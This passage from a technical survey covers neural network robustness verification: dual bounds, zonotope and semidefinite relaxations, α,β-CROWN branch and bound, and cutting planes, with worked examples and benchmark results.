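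The switching versions use triangle bounds on easy subproblems and Active Set on hard ones. The verifier estimates how many more levels of splits it needs by dividing the bound's distance from zero by the average gain per split. If the bound is −1 and each split gains 0.1, the estimated tree is ten levels deep and has 2,047 subproblems. If Active Set would raise the bound to −0.7, the tree is seven levels deep and has 255 subproblems. Active Set is then worthwhile if it takes less than about eight times as long per subproblem as triangle bounds.

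Tighter constraints aren't always the best use of time. Fast-and-Complete, a verifier with quick bounds that also tighten the intermediate bounds, averaged 57 seconds on the Deep network, though it took 712 seconds on Base. In a separate test on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a few rounds of branch and bound with triangle bounds verified 401 images in 2.5 seconds each. The two methods in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), which tighten the relaxation of each neuron without splitting, verified 390 images in 15 seconds each and 398 in 105 seconds each. Branch and bound with Active Set verified 434 images in 7 seconds each.

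### Zonotopes and hard subproblems

All these duals use boxes as intermediate bounds, which give each neuron its own interval regardless of the other neurons' values. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) keeps the Lagrangian decomposition but replaces the boxes with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + Et, where c is a centre, E is a matrix and each entry of t ranges from −1 to 1. Several neurons can depend on the same entry of t, which links their values.

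The one-layer network f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows the benefit. The neuron inputs z₁ = x and z₂ = −x form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and a single column (1, −1), which is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Before any search, with all multipliers at zero, minimising over the box gives −0.5, while minimising over the segment gives the exact margin, 0.5.

A linear function a·z is still easy to minimise over a zonotope. The minimum is a·c minus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of aᵀE. The paper's formula has a plus sign, which gives the maximum, so anyone who copies it could report an invalid bound.

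The ReLU terms are harder to minimise. Over a box, the verifier can treat each neuron separately, but Jordan and colleagues prove that minimising these terms over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a network with one hidden layer, and is therefore NP-hard. If a solver stops before it finds the minimum, its current value is too high to be a valid lower bound, as in any unfinished primal search.

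By weak duality, the inner minimum of the Lagrangian is a valid lower bound, and so is any smaller number. A verifier must therefore compute this minimum exactly or underestimate it. The same issue arises with approximate eigenvalues in the semidefinite bounds of the next section.

Jordan and colleagues get an underestimate by dividing the neurons of a layer into groups and minimising over each group separately. The sum of the separate minima can't exceed the joint minimum, because each group can be minimised at a different point. Groups of one neuron give the same bound as the box. Larger groups give tighter bounds, but their subproblems are harder to solve.

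For pairs of neurons, the verifier can compute the minimum exactly. The minimum lies at a corner of the two-dimensional zonotope, at a point where the zonotope's boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. If E has m columns, the verifier can list and compare all these candidates in time proportional to m log m. Groups of around 20 neurons need a mixed-integer solver. The solver can also stop early, provided the verifier uses the lower bound the solver has proved and not the best point it has found.

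The method, ZonoDual, searches for multipliers using pairs, then merges groups and evaluates the bound again. On a fully connected MNIST network, the first merge raised the bound by 4.79 in 1.4 seconds without changing the multipliers. Another 50 search steps with the mixed-integer solver took about 154 seconds and added only 0.78. A final evaluation with still larger groups added 5.32 in 8 seconds. Once the multipliers are reasonably good, spending the remaining time on the inner minimum evidently improves the bound more than searching further.

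The search itself seems to need exact minima. Jordan and colleagues tried to speed it up by solving the inner problems approximately, including with Frank–Wolfe, and then evaluated the bound properly afterwards. The bounds would have been valid, but the multipliers were too poor to be useful.

ZonoDual is faster than linear programming on some tasks and slower on others. On an MNIST network with 5,196 neurons, bounding only the output took 4.8 seconds with the triangle's linear program, while ZonoDual took 10.9 seconds with zonotope pairs and 23.1 seconds with merged groups. When the verifier tightened the limits of every neuron first, the linear programs took 2,132 seconds and ZonoDual took 52 seconds, starting from limits that the proximal solver had computed. ZonoDual's bounds were as good as or better than those from 512 iterations of an earlier version of Active Set, which took 289 seconds.

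On a small convolutional MNIST network, ZonoDual verified 52.6% of images in 38 seconds per image, compared with 16.6% in 6 seconds for the proximal solver. On four fully connected networks, the gain was only 2 to 9 percentage points. β-CROWN, which combines much faster bounds with splitting, verified 72.7% on the convolutional network in 7 seconds per image. Jordan and colleagues did not combine ZonoDual with splitting, and they doubt that doing so would let it overtake β-CROWN, because branch and bound may have to solve millions of subproblems.

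## Semidefinite bounds and the repair of infeasible multipliers

All the relaxations so far put linear inequalities around the ReLU. If we also allow products of variables, we can describe it exactly. The relation y = ReLU(z) holds precisely when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) ≤ 0

The first two inequalities make both factors of the product nonnegative, so the third can hold only if one factor is zero, meaning y equals 0 or z. In 2018 Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used this description to build a semidefinite relaxation for networks with several layers. They solved it with a general-purpose interior-point solver. The solver's memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, so a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes.

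Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) solve the dual of the same relaxation by gradient steps in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. Their verifier, SDP-FO, needs memory proportional only to the number of neurons. They bound the violation from above, so the dangerous error is a bound that is too low. The signs are therefore reversed from here until the discussion of SDP-CROWN below.

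### Which multipliers are admissible

SDP-FO first computes limits for every neuron by bound propagation and rescales the neurons so that each value lies between −1 and 1. The vector x contains all N values, including the network's input. The verifier then moves the three ReLU constraints and the limits, written as xᵢ² ≤ 1, into the objective with nonnegative multipliers λ. This gives a quadratic function:

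L(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)·x + ½ xᵀH(λ)x

Unlike the earlier Lagrangians, this one doesn't split into small parts, because the matrix H multiplies neurons with each other. Maximising such a function exactly is NP-hard in general. For a valid bound, though, it is enough to overestimate the maximum. Put a constant 1 in front of x to form v = (1, x), and collect g and H in one matrix:

M(λ) = [[0, gᵀ], [g, H]]

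Then L = c + ½vᵀMv. For any nonnegative numbers κ₀, …, κ_N, with diag(κ) the matrix that has them on its diagonal,

½vᵀMv = ½ Σᵢ κᵢvᵢ² − ½vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v

Each vᵢ² is at most 1, so the first term on the right is at most ½Σκᵢ. If vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v is never negative, then c + ½Σκᵢ is a valid upper bound. A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) lists equivalent conditions, including that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

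In earlier sections, we had to check at most the signs of the multipliers. The new condition constrains all the multipliers jointly, and a gradient step can easily violate it.

In the smallest example, we want an upper bound on a single variable x in [−1, 1], so the answer should be 1. Here c = 0, g = 1 and H = 0, so M = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], and the expression that must not be negative is κ₀ − 2x + κ₁x². With κ = (1, 1) it equals (1 − x)², and the bound is 1. With κ = (0, 0) it equals −2x, which is negative at x = 1, and the supposed bound of 0 is false.

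### The repair

Finding the nearest admissible multipliers would take too long on a large network. Dathathri and colleagues use a simpler correction. Adding a number to every κᵢ adds the same number to every eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M. So if the smallest eigenvalue e is negative, adding −e to every κᵢ makes the matrix positive semidefinite. Building this into the formula gives

f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½ Σᵢ [κᵢ − min(e, 0)]

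where e is the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ) and the sum has N + 1 terms. Any nonnegative λ and κ now give a certified bound, and an ordinary gradient method can search over them. The repair doesn't weaken the best possible bound either, because it leaves admissible multipliers unchanged.

| κ | ½Σκᵢ without repair | e | κ after repair | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 (false) | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
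| (1.4, 0.2) | 0.8 (false) | −0.37 | (1.77, 0.57) | 1.17 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.38 | (2, 1) | 1.5 |

On a large network, even a small shift can raise the bound substantially because it applies to every neuron. With 10,000 neurons, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 raises the bound by about 0.5. The search therefore adjusts κ as well as λ to keep the eigenvalue close to zero, so that the bound doesn't rise sharply.

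### An estimate that errs on the unsafe side

To evaluate f, the verifier needs the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with 10,000 or more rows. SDP-FO estimates it with the Lanczos algorithm, which only multiplies the matrix by vectors. Automatic differentiation computes each product in roughly the time of a few passes through the network, without storing the matrix.

The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix A is the minimum of vᵀAv over all vectors v of length 1. Lanczos searches for the minimising vector, and its estimate of the eigenvalue is too high until it finds that vector. An estimate that is too high makes the shift too small and the upper bound too low. Stopping Lanczos early while evaluating the dual function therefore causes the same problem as stopping a primal search early.

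In the one-variable example with κ = (0, 0), the matrix is −M, and its smallest eigenvalue is −1. The formula gives f = 1, which is correct. If the search had stopped at the trial vector (1, 0), it would have found vᵀ(−M)v = 0 and made no shift. The resulting upper bound, f = 0, would be false because x reaches 1 on [−1, 1].

The error can also change a verdict on real networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 neurons, the Lanczos bounds differed from the exact ones by 0.14 on average. That is small compared with the average gap of 0.60 between the certified bound and the best attack, but if Lanczos gives −0.10 and the exact bound is 0.04, the Lanczos bound seems to prove the requirement and the exact bound does not. Because the shift applies to every neuron, an eigenvalue error of only about 0.00003 is enough to cause a difference of 0.14.

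Dathathri and colleagues therefore use Lanczos only to steer the search, and compute every bound they report from an exact eigendecomposition of the final matrix. On a large convolutional network this takes about 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step. An exact decomposition at every step is out of the question, because a CIFAR-10 run can have 150,000 steps and would last more than a year. (The "exact" routine still rounds its results, a problem for a later section.)

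SDP-FO is therefore anytime only if the verifier reserves time at the end of the run. Interrupting it leaves a set of multipliers, and turning them into a certified bound takes another 5 minutes. The published pseudocode instead returns the lowest Lanczos value of the whole run, which is not a certified bound. Taking the lowest of many estimates also tends to pick the steps where Lanczos was furthest off. For networks too large for a single exact decomposition, Dathathri and colleagues suggest error bounds for Lanczos that hold with high confidence, which would make the guarantee probabilistic.

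### The 2020 results

The experiments focused on networks not trained to be easy to verify. The table shows the share of 500 test images that each method proved robust, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The first column is the share that survived a PGD attack.

| Network | Survives attack | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained against attacks | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
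| MNIST, fully connected, trained against attacks | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained for the linear program | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained on clean and attacked images | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, trained against attacks | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

These were large advances at the time, but each instance took up to 3 hours on a graphics card for the convolutional networks and about 15 minutes for the fully connected ones. On the network trained for the linear program, the semidefinite bound added less than one percentage point.

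On small networks an interior-point solver can find the relaxation's exact optimum, so the two gaps described at the start can be measured separately. For ten images on the fully connected network trained against attacks, SDP-FO's final bound was 0.10 above the optimum on average, while the optimum was 0.80 above the best attack. More steps would have tightened the bound little, but computing the intermediate bounds with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic raised the verified share from 83.0% to 91.2%.

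The bounds were looser on larger networks. On the last network in the table, SDP-FO was 31 points below the attack figure, compared with 13 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, and preliminary results on still larger networks were worse. Dathathri and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation or the optimisation is the cause.

SDP-FO can also verify quadratic requirements, which a linear program can't express directly. Dathathri and colleagues tested the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that generates an image from a short code. The squared distance between the decoder's output and the original image had to stay below a threshold when the code changed slightly. SDP-FO verified half of the test images for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle. The final eigendecomposition took about 2 hours.

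### Cheaper semidefinite relaxations

Much of the later work is aimed at reducing the computation required. One approach is to write the large matrix of products as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, so the difficult semidefinite constraint can be dropped. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) shows that this restriction is at least as tight as the full relaxation. But the problem is no longer convex, and a search over Y works from the primal side, so the value it finds is not by itself a proven bound.

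In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) apply the low-rank approach to a tighter relaxation, which also requires every entry of the matrix to be nonnegative. To show that a point found this way is the true optimum, they need multipliers that make a certificate matrix positive semidefinite. Many sets of multipliers fit the same point, and the set the solver returns may fail this test even when another would pass. They therefore search for the set that maximises the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, and can stop once that eigenvalue reaches zero. On a test network with ten hidden neurons, the method found and certified the optimum in 95% of cases. The search is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method is not yet practical for large networks.

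Another way to save time is to enforce only part of the semidefinite condition. In a positive semidefinite matrix, the square of the entry for two neurons' product is at most the product of the entries for their squares. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, impose this inequality for at most 32 selected pairs per hidden layer. Dropping the other conditions enlarges the relaxation, so the bound remains valid. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the full semidefinite program verified 86.15% of images in 329 minutes each, the reduced version verified 52.31% in 19 seconds each, and a linear program verified 12.31%. They also tried the three methods in order of speed for each incorrect digit, moving to a slower one only if the faster one failed. This also verified 86.15% of images, but took 71 minutes per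 image.

Solving a separate problem for each wrong class is slow when there are many classes. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine all the classes in one semidefinite program. On a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images in about 35 minutes each. An earlier class-by-class method took 20 hours on the single image they tried. With ten classes, the new method can be worse. On one MNIST network it certified 25 of 96 images in 98 minutes each, while the older method certified 41 in 9 minutes each.

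### SDP-CROWN: a formula with nothing to repair

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses semidefinite programming only to derive a formula, which is then inserted into ordinary bound propagation. The method is for attacks limited by the Euclidean length of the whole input change rather than by the change to each pixel. From here on, the bounds are again lower bounds on the margin.

The function f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is positive on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The two ReLUs add up to at most √2 there, so the margin is about 0.086. Bound propagation uses the range [−1, 1] of each input to replace ReLU(xᵢ) with the upper edge of its triangle relaxation, ½(xᵢ + 1). This gives f(x) ≥ 0.5 − ½(x₁ + x₂), whose minimum over the disc is about −0.207, so the bound fails to prove that f is positive.

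To see where the slack comes from, write −ReLU(x) = −½x − ½|x|. The triangles replace both |x₁| and |x₂| by 1, although no point of the disc has both values. For any λ > 0,

½|x| ≤ ½(λx² + 1/(4λ))

because the right side minus the left is half a perfect square. Adding this up over the two neurons and using x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 gives

f(x) ≥ 1.5 − ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½(λ + 1/(2λ))

Minimising over the disc gives −0.332 for λ = 2, 0.043 for λ = 1 and the exact margin, 0.086, for λ = 1/√2. Every positive λ gives a certified bound, and the formula contains no eigenvalue. Chiu and colleagues prove a general version for any slopes and any centre of the ball. It adds one parameter per layer, which the verifier can improve by gradient steps, stopping at any time. For n neurons and a ball centred at zero, the constant term can be up to √n times smaller than in ordinary bound propagation.

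On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, and an attack set an upper bound of 72.5% for any method. According to Chiu and colleagues, earlier semidefinite solvers become impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN gives up some tightness. On a small fully connected MNIST network, it verified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each, while the low-rank method of 2022 verified 53% in about 18 minutes each.

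Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks so that no layer could stretch its input much. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretches together was enough to verify 47.5% on the large network, in about a second. SDP-CROWN is much weaker on other networks, because a layer's weights turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which can be far larger.

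*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* keeps the tilted set. This brings back a large semidefinite condition, in which a multiplier has to be at least the largest eigenvalue of a matrix A. The method replaces that eigenvalue with an overestimate due to Gershgorin. For any positive numbers lᵢ, the largest eigenvalue is at most

maxᵢ (Aᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Aᵢⱼ|)

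For the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]] from the earlier example, l = (1, 1) gives 1, which is exact, and l = (1, 2) gives 2. If these values were used as the shift in SDP-FO's formula at κ = (0, 0), the upper bounds on x would be 1 and 2, both valid. A poor choice of l only loosens the bound and doesn't make it invalid, as a poor trial vector in Lanczos does. The verifier can therefore optimise l together with the other parameters and needs no exact decomposition at the end.

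The table gives verified shares for three networks. The first is the large network above, and the other two were not trained to limit how much their layers stretch the input.

| | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | CIFAR-10, trained against attacks | MNIST, trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| β-CROWN (with splitting) | 6% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 9% | 33% |
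| Affine-image version | 66.5% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Affine-image version with splitting | 70.5% | 49% | 96.5% |
| Survives attack | 72.5% | 63.5% | 98.5% |

On the second network, the affine-image version took 25 seconds per image without splitting, about three times as long as SDP-CROWN. With splitting it took 49 seconds, less than half of β-CROWN's 122. All these figures are for Euclidean attacks, so they can't be compared with SDP-FO's results for changes to individual pixels.

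## Optimised linear bounds and branch and bound: α,β-CROWN

α-CROWN and β-CROWN, two of the baselines in the last table, compute their bounds with straight lines alone. Each ambiguous ReLU gets one line above it and one below, and a backward pass through the network combines these lines into a bound on the output. More time goes into choosing better lines or into splitting the problem. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does both.

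### One backward pass as a choice of multipliers

Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN in 2018. Like Wong and Kolter's method, it works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line and each neuron's input with the weighted sum that defines it, until only the network's input is left.

The two-layer network from earlier is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(z₃), where z₃ = y₁ + y₂ − 0.5, y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). Interval arithmetic puts z₃ in [−0.5, 1.5] and the other two ReLU inputs in [−1, 1].

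1. ReLU(z₃) has a negative coefficient, so a lower bound needs the line above it, 0.75(z₃ + 0.5). This gives f ≥ 0.625 − 0.75z₃.
2. Inserting the definition of z₃ gives f ≥ 1 − 0.75y₁ − 0.75y₂.
3. Both outputs again have negative coefficients. Their upper lines, ½(z₁ + 1) and ½(z₂ + 1), give f ≥ 0.25 − 0.375z₁ − 0.375z₂.
4. Since z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, the last two terms cancel and f ≥ 0.25.

The coefficients of z₁, z₂ and z₃, with their signs reversed, are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.75. These are the multipliers at which the Lagrangian decomposition also reached 0.25, so the backward pass has evaluated the dual function at one point.

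If a ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, the pass bounds the ReLU from below with a line αz, as Wong and Kolter's method does. Salman and colleagues show that several one-pass methods differ only in how they choose the slope α. Each method chooses α by a fixed rule, so its bound doesn't improve with more time.

### Improving the slopes

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient steps. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a certified bound, so it can stop after any step.

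Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x with x in [−1, 1]. This equals ½|x|, so the margin is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αx leaves (α − 0.5)x, and the bound is

−|α − 0.5|

CROWN's two possible slopes, 0 and 1, both give a bound of −0.5, and α = 0.5 gives the exact margin. Starting from α = 0 with a step size of 0.2, the bound rises from −0.5 to −0.3 and then to −0.1. The next step overshoots to α = 0.6, where the bound is again −0.1, so the steps have to shrink. If a step takes a slope outside [0, 1], the verifier moves it back to the nearest end.

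How good can such a bound get? Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation. But the search may not find them, because the problem isn't convex when slopes from different layers multiply each other. The following network shows what can go wrong:

f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.5) − 0.25x, with x in [−1, 1]

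Its margin is 0.075, at x = 0.5. With slope α₁ for the inner ReLU and α₂ for the outer one, the bound is

0.2 − 0.5α₂ − |α₁α₂ − 0.25|

At α₁ = α₂ = 0 the bound is −0.05. Raising α₁ changes nothing while α₂ is 0, and raising α₂ lowers the bound while α₁ is below 0.5, so a gradient search that starts here never moves and never proves the requirement. If it starts at α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, where the bound is also −0.05, one step of size 0.5 raises α₂ to 0.25 and the bound to 0.075, the exact margin.

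Unlike the concave duals of the earlier sections, α-CROWN can get stuck like this, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the best bound. Its bounds are still valid, even when they are as poor as the −0.05 for this network.

### Slopes for the intermediate bounds

α-CROWN can also improve the intermediate bounds during the same search. It computes each neuron's bounds by a backward pass that starts at that neuron and has its own slopes. The final bound depends on the intermediate bounds, and therefore on all these slopes, so α-CROWN can use automatic differentiation to adjust every slope to raise the final bound.

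The number of slopes grows quickly. A network with four hidden layers of 100 ambiguous ReLUs each needs 120,000 slopes if the lower and upper bounds of every neuron have separate ones. Wang and colleagues reduce this to 1,200 by letting all the neurons in a layer share their slopes.

They tested the effect on a convolutional MNIST network trained against attacks, with ε = 0.3:

| Method | Images verified | Time per image |
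|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s |
| Linear program, intermediate bounds from CROWN | 3.5% | 22 s |
| Optimised slopes, including intermediate bounds | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| Linear program, optimised intermediate bounds | 14.0% | 40 s |

Almost all of the gain here comes from optimising the intermediate bounds. Once they are optimised, solving the final linear program exactly verifies no more images. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, all four methods verified 21.5% of images, so tighter bounds don't always increase the number verified.

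A joint search can also make some limits worse because it optimises only the final bound. A step that raises that bound may loosen a neuron's limits, which can make more neurons ambiguous later. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ version of α-CROWN that prevents this. For each neuron, Luna keeps the tighter of the new limit and the best one so far, which is safe because both are proved. Keeping the old limit would normally cut off the gradient for the slopes behind the new one, so Luna computes the gradient as if it had used the new limit. The resulting search direction is inexact, but that can only affect how good the slopes are.

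LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library that α,β-CROWN uses, on 2,004 problems from the 2025 competition. Both ran 20 steps with a limit of 300 seconds. On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On a GPU, both finished every problem, and Luna took between about a quarter and two-thirds of auto_LiRPA's time, depending on the benchmark. Their bounds were mostly about equally tight. A run counted as unfinished if it had not completed the whole analysis, although α-CROWN has a valid bound after its first full pass.

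### Branch and bound, step by step

Even with the best slopes, α-CROWN can't close the relaxation gap. Branch and bound can, because an ambiguous ReLU becomes linear once we know the sign of its input. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the requirement holds and the search ends.
2. Otherwise it picks an ambiguous ReLU with input z and creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0.
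3. It bounds both subproblems and discards any with a positive bound.
4. It runs the network on the inputs where the linear bounds are lowest. If an output is negative, that input is a counterexample.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on the remaining subproblems until none are left or time runs out.

The choice of ReLU in step 2 affects only the speed. β-CROWN's best results use filtered smart branching, which shortlists splits using rough estimates and then computes quick bounds to see which would help most.

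Splitting a ReLU by the sign of its input makes it linear in each half, but a plain backward pass doesn't enforce the sign constraint. For f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x again, with α = 1, the relaxation before the split gives f(x) ≥ 0.5x and a bound of −0.5. In the half with x ≥ 0, the ReLU equals x, so f(x) = 0.5x. A pass that still minimises over [−1, 1] returns −0.5 again, because it uses x = −1, which is outside this half.

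β-CROWN adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split condition. For z ≥ 0 it adds −βz to the objective, and for z < 0 it adds βz. Neither term can be positive where its condition holds, so the minimum is still a valid lower bound for that half. In our example, the half with x ≥ 0 now has the objective (0.5 − β)x and the bound

−|0.5 − β|

The other half, where the ReLU is zero, has the objective (β − 0.5)x and the same bound. At β = 0.5 both bounds are 0, the exact margin. If the search stopped early at β = 0.3, both bounds would be −0.2, which is still valid.

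In this network we could have shrunk the range of x instead. But for a neuron deeper in a network, the condition restricts a combination of many inputs, and the multiplier lets us account for it without describing the restricted set. The only change to CROWN's pass is one extra term after each ReLU layer. β-CROWN improves β and the slopes together, usually in 20 gradient steps.

### The bound at the moment of stopping

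The two halves together contain every allowed input, so the margin is the lower of their minima. The overall bound at any moment is therefore the lowest bound among the current subproblems. A subproblem the verifier hasn't processed yet inherits its parent's bound, which is valid because all its inputs also belong to the parent.

| | x ≥ 0 | x < 0 | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | – | – | −0.5 |
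| After the first half | 0 | −0.5 (inherited) | −0.5 |
| After both halves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the verifier stops after the first half, it has to report −0.5. Reporting 0 would assume that the output is also at least 0 on the other half. That assumption is correct here, but it would be wrong for ReLU(x) + 0.5x, which also has a minimum of 0 on the first half but equals −0.5 at x = −1.

The overall bound can therefore stay unchanged for a long time and then jump when the bound on the last weak subproblem improves. To have a good bound at every moment, a verifier should process the subproblem with the lowest bound first, because improving any other subproblem cannot raise the overall bound.

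In the pseudocode of Wang and colleagues, the verifier removes a batch of subproblems from its list, splits them, bounds the new ones and only then puts the unverified ones back. If it is stopped before that last step, the minimum over the list leaves out the whole batch. The overall bound stored at the end of the previous round is safe to return.

A new subproblem can also get a worse bound than its parent. This can't happen with an exactly solved triangle relaxation, but α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes each time and may find worse ones. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on five networks. The bound fell in at most 0.3% of parent-to-child steps on four of them and in 3.4% on the fifth. The parent's bound is still valid for the child, so the verifier can keep the higher of the two.

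Ren and colleagues use the fact that bounds nearly always rise along a path. Their verifier splits several ReLUs at once, and if this proves the subproblem, it goes back to look for the fewest splits that suffice. By skipping many subproblems in between, it reduced average running times by 17% to 30%.

### Impossible combinations and running times

Some subproblems combine splits that no input can satisfy. For example, one ReLU may receive x and another x − 0.5, while the subproblem requires x < 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. The multipliers add β₁x − β₂(x − 0.5) to the objective. If both multipliers equal β, this term is 0.5β, which grows without limit as β grows. The bound eventually becomes positive and the verifier discards the subproblem. If the search stops before then, the subproblem stays on the list and may make the overall bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

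Fast-and-Complete, an earlier verifier without these multipliers, needed a linear programming solver to detect such cases, but β-CROWN doesn't. Once every ambiguous ReLU is split, no slopes remain, and the bound is a concave function of the β's. Its maximum equals the subproblem's exact minimum. β-CROWN with branch and bound is therefore complete, although in practice it nearly always finishes or times out long before splitting every ReLU.

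On the Base network from the earlier sections, β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and about 208,000 subproblems per property. De Palma and colleagues had reported an average of 309 seconds for BaDNB. Optimising only the slopes took 234 seconds, optimising only the β's took 174, and optimising both took 140. The further reduction to 118 seconds came from the intermediate bounds.

The earlier comparison with Gurobi did not show how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the graphics card. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on Base using a single processor core, and it took 249 seconds. This is still less time than BaDNB needed on a graphics card, so the hardware explains only part of the gain.

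### Stopping early, compared with SDP-FO

Wang and colleagues also used β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier, by stopping branch and bound early and keeping the overall bound. They compared it with SDP-FO, the semidefinite verifier of the previous section, on networks from the SDP-FO paper. The allowed change was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Survives attack | SDP-FO | β-CROWN, stopped early | β-CROWN, time per image |
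|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained against attacks | 76.5% | 43.4% | 70.5% | 21 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained against attacks | 50.0% | 39.6% | 44.0% | 5.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained on clean and attacked images | 53.0% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 50 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, trained against attacks | 65.0% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 32 s |

SDP-FO takes more than 20 hours per image for MNIST and more than 25 hours for CIFAR-10, because it needs two to three hours for each wrong label. Repeating those runs on all their images would have taken Wang and colleagues too long, so they copied the SDP-FO percentages from the 2020 paper. Small differences in the table may therefore come from the choice of images.

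A second experiment compared β-CROWN's and SDP-FO's bounds on the difference between the correct label's score and the runner-up's, for 100 images on each of two networks. β-CROWN ran for 3 minutes and SDP-FO for 178 minutes on average, and β-CROWN's bound was tighter for every image.

Few papers plot the bound against time, but Wang and colleagues did so for four MNIST images. β-CROWN's bound rose quickly and stayed above the one from branch and bound with Active Set, De Palma and colleagues' solver for tighter relaxations. SDP-FO's bounds were so loose during the first three minutes that they fell outside the plots. SDP-FO has the tighter relaxation for a single problem, but β-CROWN can bound a very large number of subproblems in the time SDP-FO takes to produce a useful bound.

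### Cuts from finished subproblems

Plain branch and bound discards each subproblem it verifies, without using the result on the remaining ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, which turns each verified subproblem into a constraint for the others.

Let δ be 1 if a neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, as in the tighter relaxation of Anderson and colleagues. Suppose the verifier has proved the requirement for all inputs that make neurons 1 and 3 inactive. From then on it only needs to consider inputs that make at least one of them active:

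δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1

This inequality, called a cutting plane or cut, can exclude fractional values of δ that the relaxation would otherwise allow, which tightens the bound. In general, if A is the set of neurons that the verified subproblem fixed as active and I the set it fixed as inactive, the cut is

Σ (j in A) δⱼ − Σ (j in I) δⱼ ≤ |A| − 1

Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier, and as usual every admissible choice gives a valid bound.

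Unlike the constraints in earlier sections, this cut removes true behaviours of the network, though only ones the verifier has already shown to be safe, so the new bound covers only the rest. Suppose the margin is 0.02 and the lowest output lies in the verified part. With the cut, the bound for the rest might rise to 0.3. This proves the requirement, but 0.3 is not a lower bound on the margin. A negative bound, which an interrupted run usually has, still holds for all inputs, because the output is above zero throughout the verified part.

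In their simplest form, these cuts add nothing within the same search tree. If the first split was on neuron 1, every subproblem on the other side of that split has δ₁ = 1 and already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten its cuts. It drops the splits that seem to have contributed least to the proof, based on their multipliers and how much each one raised the bound, and then bounds the subproblem again. If it can still prove the requirement with only neuron 3 fixed as inactive, the cut becomes δ₃ ≥ 1, which makes neuron 3 active in all remaining subproblems. BICCOS also grows several small search trees at the start, because a cut from one tree can rule out cases that another has not yet excluded.

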